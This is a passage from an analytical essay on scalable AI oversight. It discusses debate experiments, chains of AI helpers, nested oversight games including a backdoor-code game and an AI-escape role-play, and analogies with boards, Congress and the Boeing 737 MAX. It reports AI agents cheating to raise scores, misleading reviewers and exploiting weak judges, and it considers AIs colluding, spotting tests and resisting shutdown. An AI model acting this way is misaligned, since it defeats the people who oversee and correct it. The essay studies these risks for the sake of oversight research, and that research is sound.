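Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with mainstream views and people sceptical of the scientific consensus judge factual claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after a debate, but went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent after consultancy. Consultancy lowered accuracy most when the AI argued against judges with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell from 65.5 to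 52.6 per cent.

Elasky and colleagues used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones on programming problems and logic puzzles that had known answers. A proposer gave a solution, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. They tested five pairs of models and scored the judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate improved the score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three pairs and had no effect for the other two.

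In one of the successful pairs, the judge could solve only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles itself, while the model it was judging could solve 62.5 per cent. Across the three pairs, judges endorsed wrong solutions, the error a verifier most needs to avoid, 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often, and rejected right ones about as often as before.

Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of summarising them. A single critique did almost as well as a full debate with rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

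Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked 507 non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about the topic. The AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debates and served as the consultant.

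| What the judges received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote in a small group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate are statistically significant, but the final level of 57.6 per cent is less impressive, since guessing would give 50. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges. With so few, chance could explain both that difference and the final gap of about 9 points between debate and consultancy. The voting results come from reanalysing the same kinds of judgement, so they aren't separate confirmation.

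Judges were more reliable when they were confident. Carro and colleagues found that 75 per cent of judgements were right when people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 27.6 per cent of judgements were that confident. If an error rate of one in four is tolerable, an overseer could accept those judgements and send the rest to an expert.

AI judges gained less. When Carro and colleagues did not give these judges false beliefs beforehand, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Other models showed no significant change.

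Even the best of these judges have error rates far above one in a million. Freivalds' checker reaches that rate by repeating its test, which works because each set of coin tosses is independent. People who share a misconception will make the same mistake. If judges who are right 57.6 per cent of the time made independent errors, a majority vote of 101 of them would be right about 94 per cent of the time, but there is no reason to expect independence on a question that misleads most people. Carro and colleagues found that increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven made no significant difference.

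A debater may also learn what misleads the judge. Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. They cite another study in which training by debate reduced reward hacking, where an AI earns a high score without properly doing the task. These findings are compatible because a method can work better than the alternative and still leave debaters some room to cheat.

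### Where checking stops helping

A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. Suppose an AI writes a payroll program along with a proof that it calculates every salary correctly. The program could also email the salaries to a stranger, and the proof would still be valid. People could add secrecy to the specification, but they would have to think of it first. A more powerful checker wouldn't help, because it would be checking the program against the same incomplete specification.

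If people can't state the property precisely, they have to rely on something like debate, and the result is only as good as the judge's answers to the small questions the debate narrows to. Two AIs arguing about whether a hospital is well run may narrow their dispute to whether one ward's staff treat patients kindly. That question is easier to investigate, but two honest judges could still disagree about it.

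Interactive proofs also assume that the prover does nothing except send messages. An AI agent with access to a company's network can do harm before it submits anything for the company to check. The company can address part of this risk by making the agent submit each action as a proposal, such as a payment to approve or a program to inspect. It still needs a boundary that stops the agent from acting without approval, because checking answers can't do that.

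*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what else a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. The agent must have become good at debating, success in debate must imply that it is mostly honest, and it must not become much less honest once in use. The setting must also tolerate some errors, as a laboratory can if it can repeat an experiment whose result turns out to be false.

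Rejecting an answer also has to be safe. In mathematics it usually is, because a conjecture without an acceptable proof remains open. But a hospital that acted only on diagnoses with a machine-checkable justification would reject many correct ones, and some patients could die waiting for treatment.

An AI can also withhold a correct answer. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave its model roughly 4,000 problems and that most yielded no published result. A Lean check can verify a submitted proof, but if no proof is submitted, it can't show whether the model failed to find one or withheld one it found.

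## If AI systems help the overseers, who oversees those systems?

People have to oversee some of the helper systems, but not necessarily all of them, and not always while they are running. A chain of helpers can be safe if it ends in something people can check themselves and the helpers don't all make the same mistakes.

Many overseers already depend on such help. Someone who trusts a machine-checked proof relies on Lean, and software at Anthropic picks the 50 or so agent transcripts that reach a person each week. Amplification means increasing the variety available to a regulator through tools, staff, organisation or AI assistance. In Ashby's inequality, amplification raises V(R), whereas attenuation lowers V(D).

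### How a small choice produces a larger one

An amplifier takes in a little of something and gives out a lot. Ashby pointed out that most amplifiers use their input to control a large supply from somewhere else, rather than magnifying the input itself. When a crane driver moves a handle, an engine supplies all the energy that lifts the load, so the crane doesn't break the law of conservation of energy.

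Ashby thought people could amplify regulation in the same way. In his example, someone has to correct the temperature of a water-bath 100 times a day for a year. Each correction is a choice between warmer and cooler, or 1 bit, so the year's work takes 36,500 bits of selection. If making a thermostat takes 1,000 bits of selection, using it for the year amplifies that selection about 36 times.

Under the law of requisite variety, a regulator can't exceed its own variety, but it can add variety from another source. In another of Ashby's examples, twenty mechanics can't control the temperature and humidity of 2,000 rooms by hand, but they may be able to keep the rooms' air conditioners working. Each air conditioner measures the conditions in its own room, so the mechanics don't have to handle that information. The people who designed and built the machines supply the rest of the extra selection.

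In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) extended the idea to problems too hard for people. Suppose a man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to call Green, a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a 15.6-bit selection.

Ashby argued that a machine can select things its designer did not specify, and so can do more than the designer. His example was the Homeostat, a machine that tried settings from a random collection of about 300,000 until four needles were stable in the middle of their range. The designer chose the goal and built the test for it, but did not know which settings would pass. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* makes the same point about chess. A computer can play better than its programmer if it examines more alternatives and remembers its successes and failures, but not if it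 only follows the programmer's list of good moves.

Ashby hoped that such machines would eventually solve social and economic problems. People might ask for a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and at least £500 a year for every family, and the machine would search for a stable way to achieve this. These targets would be its essential variables, and it would not protect anything that people had left off the list, such as a free press.

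### The regress

If people use an AI helper because they lack the variety to oversee another AI, they may also lack the variety to oversee the helper. The argument runs as follows:

1. People lack the variety to oversee a certain AI unaided.
2. A helper that makes up the difference is itself beyond what people can oversee.
3. People can rely on the helper only if someone oversees it while it works.
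4. Since people can't do this, they need a further helper.
5. The further helper is also beyond what people can oversee.
6. Therefore, the chain of helpers either never ends or ends with one that nobody oversees.

Ashby considered a similar regress. He asked where regulators come from, and answered that either natural selection or another regulator must make them. He accepted this because natural selection can start the chain, and a regulator can make another with more capacity than its own. This explains how a powerful helper can exist, but not how people could know that it does what they want.

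The law of requisite variety applies to a helper only to the extent that the helper can cause trouble. In an earlier example, an overseer had eight responses that could each deal with at most 64 disturbances, so at least 512 out of 1,024 got through. A helper that adds eight more such responses removes that minimum. If the helper can also go wrong in 100 ways, there are 1,124 disturbances and at least 100 get through, still far fewer than 512.

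A second helper might add two responses and three new ways of going wrong. The 18 responses could then handle up to 1,152 disturbances, and there would be only 1,127. The regress shrinks in this example because each helper covers more disturbances than it creates. If the second helper had added 200 new ways of going wrong, the shortfall would have grown.

### Helpers that do one job

A helper can exceed people at one task and still be easy to oversee, which contradicts the second premise. For example, a calculator does arithmetic far faster than any person, but nobody needs another machine to oversee it.

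A narrow helper can even beat a much more capable opponent. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs to play a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and the first to reach 21 wins. The player who goes first can always win by bringing the count to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21. Anyone can check a program that follows this rule, and a superintelligence that moved second would lose to it. In their tests, the programs stopped improving once the models were capable enough to discover the best strategy.

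Most oversight has no such simple rule. A helper that decides whether a change to a bank's software is sabotage may need nearly as much skill as the AI that wrote the change. The bank can still limit what the helper does, for example by letting it raise an alarm but not edit the software. The helper then can't damage the software directly, but it can fail to raise an alarm.

### Checking a helper before use

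People don't have to oversee a helper while it works if it has been tested beforehand. Those who install a thermostat don't watch it all day, because they or the manufacturer have already tested it. Similarly, if an AI helper makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen cases with known answers, people can be 95 per cent confident that it gets fewer than about one in 1,000 such cases wrong.

Testing an AI helper has to take less time than the helper saves. Suppose a helper saves a company 2,000 hours of work a year and takes 100 hours to test. If its developer releases a new version every month and each version needs the same tests, testing takes 1,200 hours a year, which is most of the time saved.

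The result also applies only to cases like those in the test. An AI trying to get past the helper will look for cases unlike them. A capable helper may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only until the test is over, like the deceptive AI in the earlier example. A thermostat can't do this, so a test that is enough for a thermostat may be far from enough for a general-purpose AI.

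### A ladder of small gaps

People could start with a helper only slightly more capable than themselves. Once they trusted it, it could oversee a slightly more capable system, and so on up to the AI they wanted to control. Not every helper would then be beyond human oversight, because people can oversee the first one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, where "scalable oversight" refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they can't judge unaided.

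Errors compound when oversight passes through several steps. If each of five steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. For all five to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each would have to succeed about 99 per cent of the time. Using fewer steps leaves fewer chances to fail, but each step then has to cover a larger gap in ability.

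Engels and colleagues model this trade-off with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the overseer has a rating of G at its task and the system trying to defeat it has a rating of H, the overseer's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A lead of 400 points therefore gives odds of 10 to 1. Suppose an overseer succeeds 99 per cent of the time against an equally capable system, but only half the time against one that is 800 points more capable. Suppose also that both sides' ratings at the task rise one point for every point of general ability. The model then gives these results for an 800-point gap:

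| Number of steps | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 82.6% |
| 4 | 96.9% | 88.3% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 86.8% |
| 16 | 98.7% | 80.9% |

A few steps help a lot here, but 16 are worse than two. The ladder works only because the overseer starts with a large advantage over an equally capable system. If it succeeded only half the time against such a system, its chance of covering the 800 points would be 1 per cent in one step and 0.3 per cent in four.

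Engels and colleagues estimated these quantities for real models by having language models play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to maintain it. They then calculated how well the best ladder would do if the final system were 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
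| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a deliberate hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who guessed would be right about half the time. All these success rates are far too low for overseeing anything dangerous. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite a United States standard that requires core damage in a nuclear reactor to occur less than once in 10,000 years.

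Engels and colleagues ran single-step games, fitted lines to the results and multiplied the probabilities to estimate how a ladder of overseers would perform. They did not test a whole ladder. The models tried to deceive because their prompts told them to, and they might behave differently if training had given them a lasting goal. The games were also simpler than real oversight. Many of the hidden flaws would be obvious to a human programmer, and an AI that can talk its way out of a fictional laboratory might not be able to escape a real one. The estimates are therefore a better guide to how errors accumulate than to the risk from any real system.

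In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability improved the overseer's play more than its opponent's. In Backdoor Code it helped the opponent more, mainly because more capable models were better at producing flaws that worked, not at hiding them. The case for a ladder may depend on choosing a form of oversight in which greater ability helps overseers more than the systems they oversee.

A developer may have to repeat this process for every new generation of AI. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of failing, any failure is permanent, and there is a new attempt every six months, the chance that people are still in control falls to half after about three years and four months.

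### Helpers that check one another

People could also have several helpers check each other's work, so that overseeing one helper doesn't require adding another. Suppose three helpers examine every action and each misses 10 per cent of the harmful ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.1 per cent of the harmful actions.

Helpers with similar training may well make the same mistakes. Suppose that half of each helper's misses, or 5 per cent of all harmful actions, come from a blind spot that all three share. Together they would miss just over 5 per cent of harmful actions, about 50 times as many as before. Adding a hundred more helpers with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 5 per cent.

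Ashby also argued that when chance is used to supplement a selection, its source has to be uncorrelated with the system under study. Yesterday's price of a gold share can serve as a random number in an experiment on a rat in a maze, but not in a study of the stock market. If the helper and the AI it oversees are built from the same model, their faults are likely to be correlated. A company could use models from different developers, but these may have learned from much of the same text, so it would still need to measure how often they fail together.

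People can miss the same errors as the helpers, too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI safety research by AI agents could fail even without sabotage. Some of the work is hard to judge, so it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. People would then trust an unsafe system. Helpers could also fail together on purpose, since two AIs with the same forbidden goal would have little reason to report each other.

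### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker overseer to teach a stronger system rather than to catch its mistakes. Researchers train a strong model on a weak model's answers, some of which are wrong, and test whether the strong model does better than the weak one. According to *DC-W2S* (2026), Burns and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can, because the strong model already has better internal representations of the subject.

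The usual measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. If the teacher scores 60 per cent and the student could score 90 per cent with perfect teaching, a student that scores 75 per cent has recovered half the gap. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a test with a student about eight times the size of its teacher. Two human researchers spent seven days on methods from earlier research and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. A team of AI agents then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97 per cent. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

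The result has not yet carried over to practice. The results "vanished in production", according to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The agents also found ways to score well without properly doing the task, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents. Researchers also need to know the right answers to calculate how much of the gap a student has recovered, but people overseeing a superhuman AI often won't know them.

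*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites a proof that weak-to-strong generalisation can occur even in random feature networks, a simple kind of neural network. *Trust Functions* (2026) argues for methods that learn which of the teacher's answers to trust.

The kind of mistake a teacher makes probably matters as much as the number. A student can still learn the general pattern if its teacher mislabels a random 10 per cent of emails as spam or not spam, but if the teacher mislabels every email from a bank, the student may learn that error as a rule. In Anthropic's test, nothing led the student to hide what it knew or pretend to learn. The experiment therefore shows that a weak teacher can draw out a strong student's ability, but not that a weak overseer can control a strong system whose goals differ from the overseer's.

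### AI systems that make other AI systems safer

Developers are also testing AI agents that do safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in small AI models. The faults included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy, which here means abandoning the truth to agree with a user.

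For each fault, five agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them. A separate program scored the results on three to five public tests whose questions the agents couldn't see. For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents knew nothing about. The improvement carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

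Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' best result was also the highest of roughly 150, so some of the difference may be luck. The agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150.

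In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 improved a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, by creating training examples for it. The two models score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of ability. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent in an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released.

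Of these studies, this one comes closest to a real rung of the ladder, but the rung is small. The early version had already received some safety training, and the audit covered only the ten faults the agents were trying to fix. Deception was one of those faults, but the models being trained were not set up to work against the agents training them. In this respect the study was easier than the games Engels and colleagues ran, where the stronger side was trying to win.

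The AI helpers sometimes cheated. Of 1,601 methods, 39 (2.4 per cent) involved confirmed cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In some cases an agent tried to mislead its reviewer. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39, but the model that confirmed the cheating also ran the agents, so it could share their blind spots, and nobody knows how much cheating it missed. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

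Anthropic announced the study under the title *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026). The paper's title leaves out "reliably" and adds an important restriction, "well-characterized". People had already identified each fault and built ways to measure it, so they made the small selection in Ashby's scheme and the agents made the large one. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates running experiments from deciding what to measure, and says designing the measures is often the hardest part of empirical safety research.

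### Where the chain can end

Whether the regress is serious depends on the helper and what it reports. Suppose a company has a helper look for errors in a long contract that another AI drafted. If the helper reports that two clauses contradict each other, a lawyer can read them and see whether it is right. No other system has to check that report, even if the helper is far more capable than the lawyer and nobody knows how it found the contradiction.

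If the helper reports that the contract has no errors, its report gives the lawyer much less that she can check. She could rely on the helper's record with earlier contracts if this contract is similar and the helper has no reason to mislead her. She could also ask an unrelated helper to look for errors. Neither would make her certain, but the remaining risk may be acceptable if a court can correct a bad clause later.

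Suppose a developer asks an AI whether its more capable successor is safe to release. The AI says yes, but nobody can follow its reasons, it came from the same training as the successor, and a mistake would be irreversible. A third AI from that training could agree without giving people much more reason to believe the answer, so adding it would not resolve the regress. The developer would need evidence that people could check themselves, or would have to limit what the successor could do.

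## Do owners, boards and legislatures show that simple principals can govern complex agents?

Owners, boards and legislatures show in part that simple principals can govern complex agents. Boards and legislatures often keep a few important outcomes within limits even though the organisations below them have far more variety. But they rely on laws, shared norms and other people's help, and some of that support may be missing when the agent is an AI.

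The precedent argument is that if boards and legislatures can govern organizations with more variety than they have, then having less variety than an agent doesn't rule out controlling it. A board of twelve might govern a firm with 100,000 employees. If each employee made one yes-or-no choice a day, the firm's daily choices could have a variety of 100,000 bits, while the directors' votes on a motion have at most 12. The United States Congress has 535 voting members and oversees around two million civilian employees.

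This is consistent with Ashby's law, because most of the 100,000 bits don't threaten anything the board wants to protect. The 12 bits also understate the board's capacity, because they leave out the help it gets from managers, accountants and courts. Developers overseeing an AI would need to know which of these kinds of help they could also use.

### How a small board governs a large firm

Economists call someone who delegates work a principal and the person who does it an agent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes two standard obstacles for the principal. An agent may have private information, such as what a job costs, or may take actions the principal can't see, such as working slowly.

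Wikisum's *Kiewiet and McCubbins*, a set of anonymous student notes on a book about delegation, lists four remedies. Before delegating, a principal can design the contract and screen candidates. Afterwards, it can monitor the agent and set up institutions that check it. Firms use several mechanisms of these kinds, which work on variety in different ways:

| Mechanism | What it does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
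| Summary reports | Reduce millions of sales to a page of figures | Attenuation |
| Budgets | Rule out spending above a limit | Attenuation |
| Incentives | Make managers less likely to choose actions that hurt the owners | Attenuation |
| Audits | Add the auditors' time and skill to the board's | Amplification |
| Competition among agents | Lets rivals expose bad work and offer to replace whoever did it | Amplification |
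| Dismissal | Gives the board one response to many kinds of bad management | Repeated outcomes |

A board can dismiss a chief executive for any kind of failure, just as one switch can turn off a grid of lamps whatever pattern they form. The board therefore doesn't need a separate remedy for each failure, but it does need an acceptable replacement.

A good incentive can save the principal from having to watch the agent. Suppose a shop makes £100,000 a year if its manager works hard and £60,000 if she doesn't, and she would give up £20,000 to avoid the hard work. On a fixed salary, she has no financial reason to work hard. If she instead rents the shop for £70,000 and keeps the profit, she ends up £10,000 ahead by working hard, even after subtracting the £20,000, and loses £10,000 if she doesn't. The owner gets £70,000 without needing to know how hard she works. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield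 note that this solution requires an agent who doesn't mind risk and has enough money to bear a loss.

Ashby remarked that a team's capacity can exceed that of its individual members only if the team is well organised, and gave the example of a chess club playing the world champion. If twenty members all study the same obvious move, the club will probably play little better than one of them. They could do better by dividing up the possible moves and comparing what they find, although someone would still have to recognise the best one. A board has much the same problem if its twelve directors all read the same summary from the chief executive.

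### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether Congress controls the agencies it creates. Some thought policy had become so complex that Congress had to delegate it to officials it couldn't effectively oversee, a view close to the variety argument about AI. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) replied that Congress was overseeing the agencies in a less visible way.

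McCubbins and Schwartz distinguished two methods of congressional oversight. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of agencies on its own initiative, looking for violations. In a "fire alarm" system, it sets rules and procedures that let others notice violations and complain, then responds. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, they argued that Congress rationally prefers fire alarms. Laws often state their goals vaguely, so inspectors may not be able to tell that an agency has broken the law until somebody complains. A complaint also identifies a particular agency and a particular citizen.

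Suppose an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year and wrongly refuses 100 of them. Congressional staff have time to read 500 files a year. If they choose files at random, they will find one wrong refusal every two years on average. If half of the people wrongly refused complain, along with 450 people who were correctly refused, the staff can read all 500 complaints and find 50 wrong refusals a year, 100 times as many as they would find by choosing files at random.

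Fire alarms combine amplification with attenuation. Thousands of claimants do the searching, and only their complaints reach Congress. But the method depends on people who know something has gone wrong and have a reason to report it. If the agency had overpaid 100 people, few of them would complain, and the slow random search would work better. Complaints also usually come after the harm has begun, so fire alarms are of little use against irreversible harm.

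It is harder to establish whether Congress controls its agencies this way. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), an article in the policy magazine *Regulation*, argued that Congress controls agencies largely through budgets and appointments, so it needn't hold many hearings. According to Wikisum's summary, *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that such theories assume control and then illustrate how it might work. He added that members of Congress have bigger concerns than most agencies' behaviour, and will answer an alarm only when they have an electoral reason to.

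Later work supports a middle position. Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, found that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Frequent oversight isn't necessarily effective, but Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, concludes that oversight significantly affects what agencies do, even though Congress is poorly designed to provide it. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe scholars who reached opposite conclusions by assumption. Some assumed that expert officials would use their knowledge to mislead legislators, and others assumed that the oversight they saw was sufficient. People could make either mistake about AI, by treating its expertise as proof that oversight must fail or a busy review team as proof that oversight works.

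### What a principal can match at each scale

Congress can decide how much to spend on schools, but it can't decide what each pupil should read next. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, extend Ashby's law to cover such differences of scale. They divide a system X into parts x₁, x₂ and so on, and pair each part with the conditions it must respond to, y₁, y₂ and so on. The system matches its environment Y if

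H(yᵢ | xᵢ) = 0 for every i.

This means a part never gives the same response to two conditions that need different responses. Conditions that can share a response count as one condition, which allows for the repeated outcomes that stronger versions of Ashby's law leave out.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam measure complexity in bits at each scale n, where behaviour at a larger scale involves more parts acting together. Under their multi-scale law, a system that matches its environment must satisfy

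C_X(n) ≥ C_Y(n) at every scale n.

Suppose a ministry has four regional offices, each of which chooses between two policies. If they choose independently, and each policy is equally likely, the ministry has 4 bits of complexity at scale 1 and none at larger scales. If headquarters makes one choice for all four, the ministry has 1 bit at each scale from 1 to 4. The total is 4 bits either way, so the ministry gains large-scale complexity by giving up small-scale complexity. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of a national education policy that can't suit towns with different needs. Towns would also do badly if each set its own policy on international trade.

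A principal may therefore match its agent at a coarse scale but not at a fine one. A board can choose which countries to enter, while branch managers deal with individual customers. In *Special Operations Forces*, a paper on military organisation, Norman and Bar-Yam (2016) point out that hierarchies filter out detail as information moves upwards, and that small-scale decisions need that detail. They recommend hierarchy for large coordinated actions and local autonomy for complex local ones.

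A board can usually miss most details without serious harm because their effects stay small. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* compares such disturbances to raindrops, which a large surface deflects without responding to each one. The danger is a small detail that has large effects.

### What the regulator missed in the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had a detail of this kind in flight-control software called MCAS. The software could push the aircraft's nose down by moving part of the tail, and it relied on a single sensor to detect when the nose was too high. False readings activated MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

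The principal in this case was the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify new aircraft in the United States. It had far fewer engineers than the manufacturers, so it amplified its capacity by authorising some Boeing employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf, but Boeing still paid them.

During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far one MCAS activation could move the tail, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and let the software operate at lower speeds. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

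One FAA group decided how much training pilots would need. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group about a change that let MCAS operate over a wider range of speeds. The group then removed MCAS from its report, and pilots' manuals did not mention it. Other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the wider range, but the group deciding on training did not have that information. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

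The training group thought the software would operate only in rare conditions, and could not see that it could now act during ordinary low-speed flight. The group therefore treated two designs as the same when they called for different training. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep training requirements low, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

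The first crash was a fire alarm, but the aircraft kept flying, and a second crash came less than five months later. Boeing eventually changed the software to compare two sensors and to act only once each time both indicated that the nose was too high. The change protects passengers from a single faulty sensor without anyone in Washington having to watch for it.

### How AI agents differ from employees

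The FAA missed something vital at Boeing even though Boeing's employees had roughly the same abilities as the FAA's engineers, worked at human speed and could go to prison for fraud. Some or all of this may not be true of an AI agent, which makes the precedent weaker for AI oversight.

Oversight is easier when the overseer and the overseen have similar abilities. An auditor who reads a firm's accounts, for example, can usually follow what the accountant did. People also work slowly, which limits the damage they can do between checks. A dishonest clerk who falsifies 10 invoices a day will have falsified about 600 by the time of a quarterly audit, whereas an AI that falsifies 10,000 a day would have reached about 600,000.

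Employees can also inform on one another. Suppose a fraud needs 50 people, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is only about 8 per cent. If 50 copies of one AI model carried out the fraud and all made the same decision about reporting it, the chance of no report would be 95 per cent. As with AI helpers that check one another, using different models would help only if they didn't share faults.

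The overseer of an AI has some advantages over the employer of a chief executive. A developer can record everything an agent does, put it through the same situation a thousand times and change its goals by retraining it, which no employer can do with an executive. These advantages are greatest when the AI doesn't recognise the tests or resist the retraining.

### The vase in the robot's path

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the comparison with human agents is useful because nobody can write a complete contract, one that specifies the agent's reward for every action in every situation. People can't foresee every situation, and courts can't verify everything that happened. An AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour during training, has similar gaps. One system trained to earn points in a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling the same targets without ever finishing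 the race.

In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. A vase later appears in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward includes no penalty for breaking vases. A human worker with an equally incomplete contract would walk around the vase. She knows that an employer, a court or other people would hold her responsible for breaking it, and she might feel ashamed.

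Norms and courts remove many disturbances before the employer gives any instructions. This is a large part of how twelve directors can govern 100,000 people, and the count of 12 bits leaves it out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that aligning AI will also require outside norms. They consider listing those norms in advance as hopeless as writing a complete contract, and instead propose building systems that can work out what the norms imply in a new situation. Language models trained on human writing already have much more information about vases than the robot did, but an agent can know a norm and still break it.

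They also draw a warning about incentives from economics. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary can work better. Similarly, strongly rewarding a self-driving car for speed could make it drive less considerately, so its designers may do better with a weaker reward.

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out in practice. They report that a principal can sometimes encourage an agent to learn more by staying uninformed, because an agent who expects a well-informed principal to overrule it has less reason to investigate the options. Staying uninformed may suit a board with a trustworthy manager, but it would be a poor choice for an overseer who needs to find out whether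 an AI is trustworthy.

### Why fines and dismissal may not work

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses the same theory to identify the problems with AI agents, but doubts that the usual solutions will work. In his example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on an online shopping platform. The user may not know what the agent has found out, which methods it thinks it may use, or whether it has handed part of the work to other agents.

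Pay and fines work on people because people want money. An AI agent doesn't want money by default, and a threat of prison won't deter a system that doesn't value its freedom. Designers might be able to give it such desires, but Kolt warns that an agent that cared about its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom might resist shutdown. He adds that AI agents often do harm because they are incompetent at an unfamiliar task, which a better incentive wouldn't fix.

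The companies that make and use AI agents do care about money and reputation, so the law can still give them a reason to restrict their agents. Kolt's principles for governing AI agents include liability, making the agents' activity visible, and having them serve more interests than the user's. Liability fits the precedent well because it puts pressure on a principal who can respond to it. But the company still needs a way to control the agent, which liability doesn't provide.

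An AI agent may also be harder to dismiss than a human manager. A firm can lose a lot of money by switching off an agent that does important work, and Kolt notes that some agents might be able to resist. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks might not be effective, and that close oversight is expensive and undermines the main reason for using an autonomous agent. A board faces the same trade-off when it hires a manager to save itself work, but the law and the manager's colleagues already do part of the supervising.

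Legal scholars have not settled how to adapt agency law, the body of law on people who act for others, to AI agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the field, reports that several scholars think agency law needs changes before it can cover AI agents. One proposal would treat AI agents as "legal actors" that have duties without being legal persons.

In a later article, *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) argues that highly capable agents would also use contracts and courts for their own tasks, and would help write, interpret and enforce the law. A board can rely on a court partly because the managers it might sue don't run the court. If AI agents did much of a court's work, a company suing over an agent's conduct would need to know how independent the court's agents were of that agent.

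## Is the gap between AI regulators and frontier developers a lack of variety?

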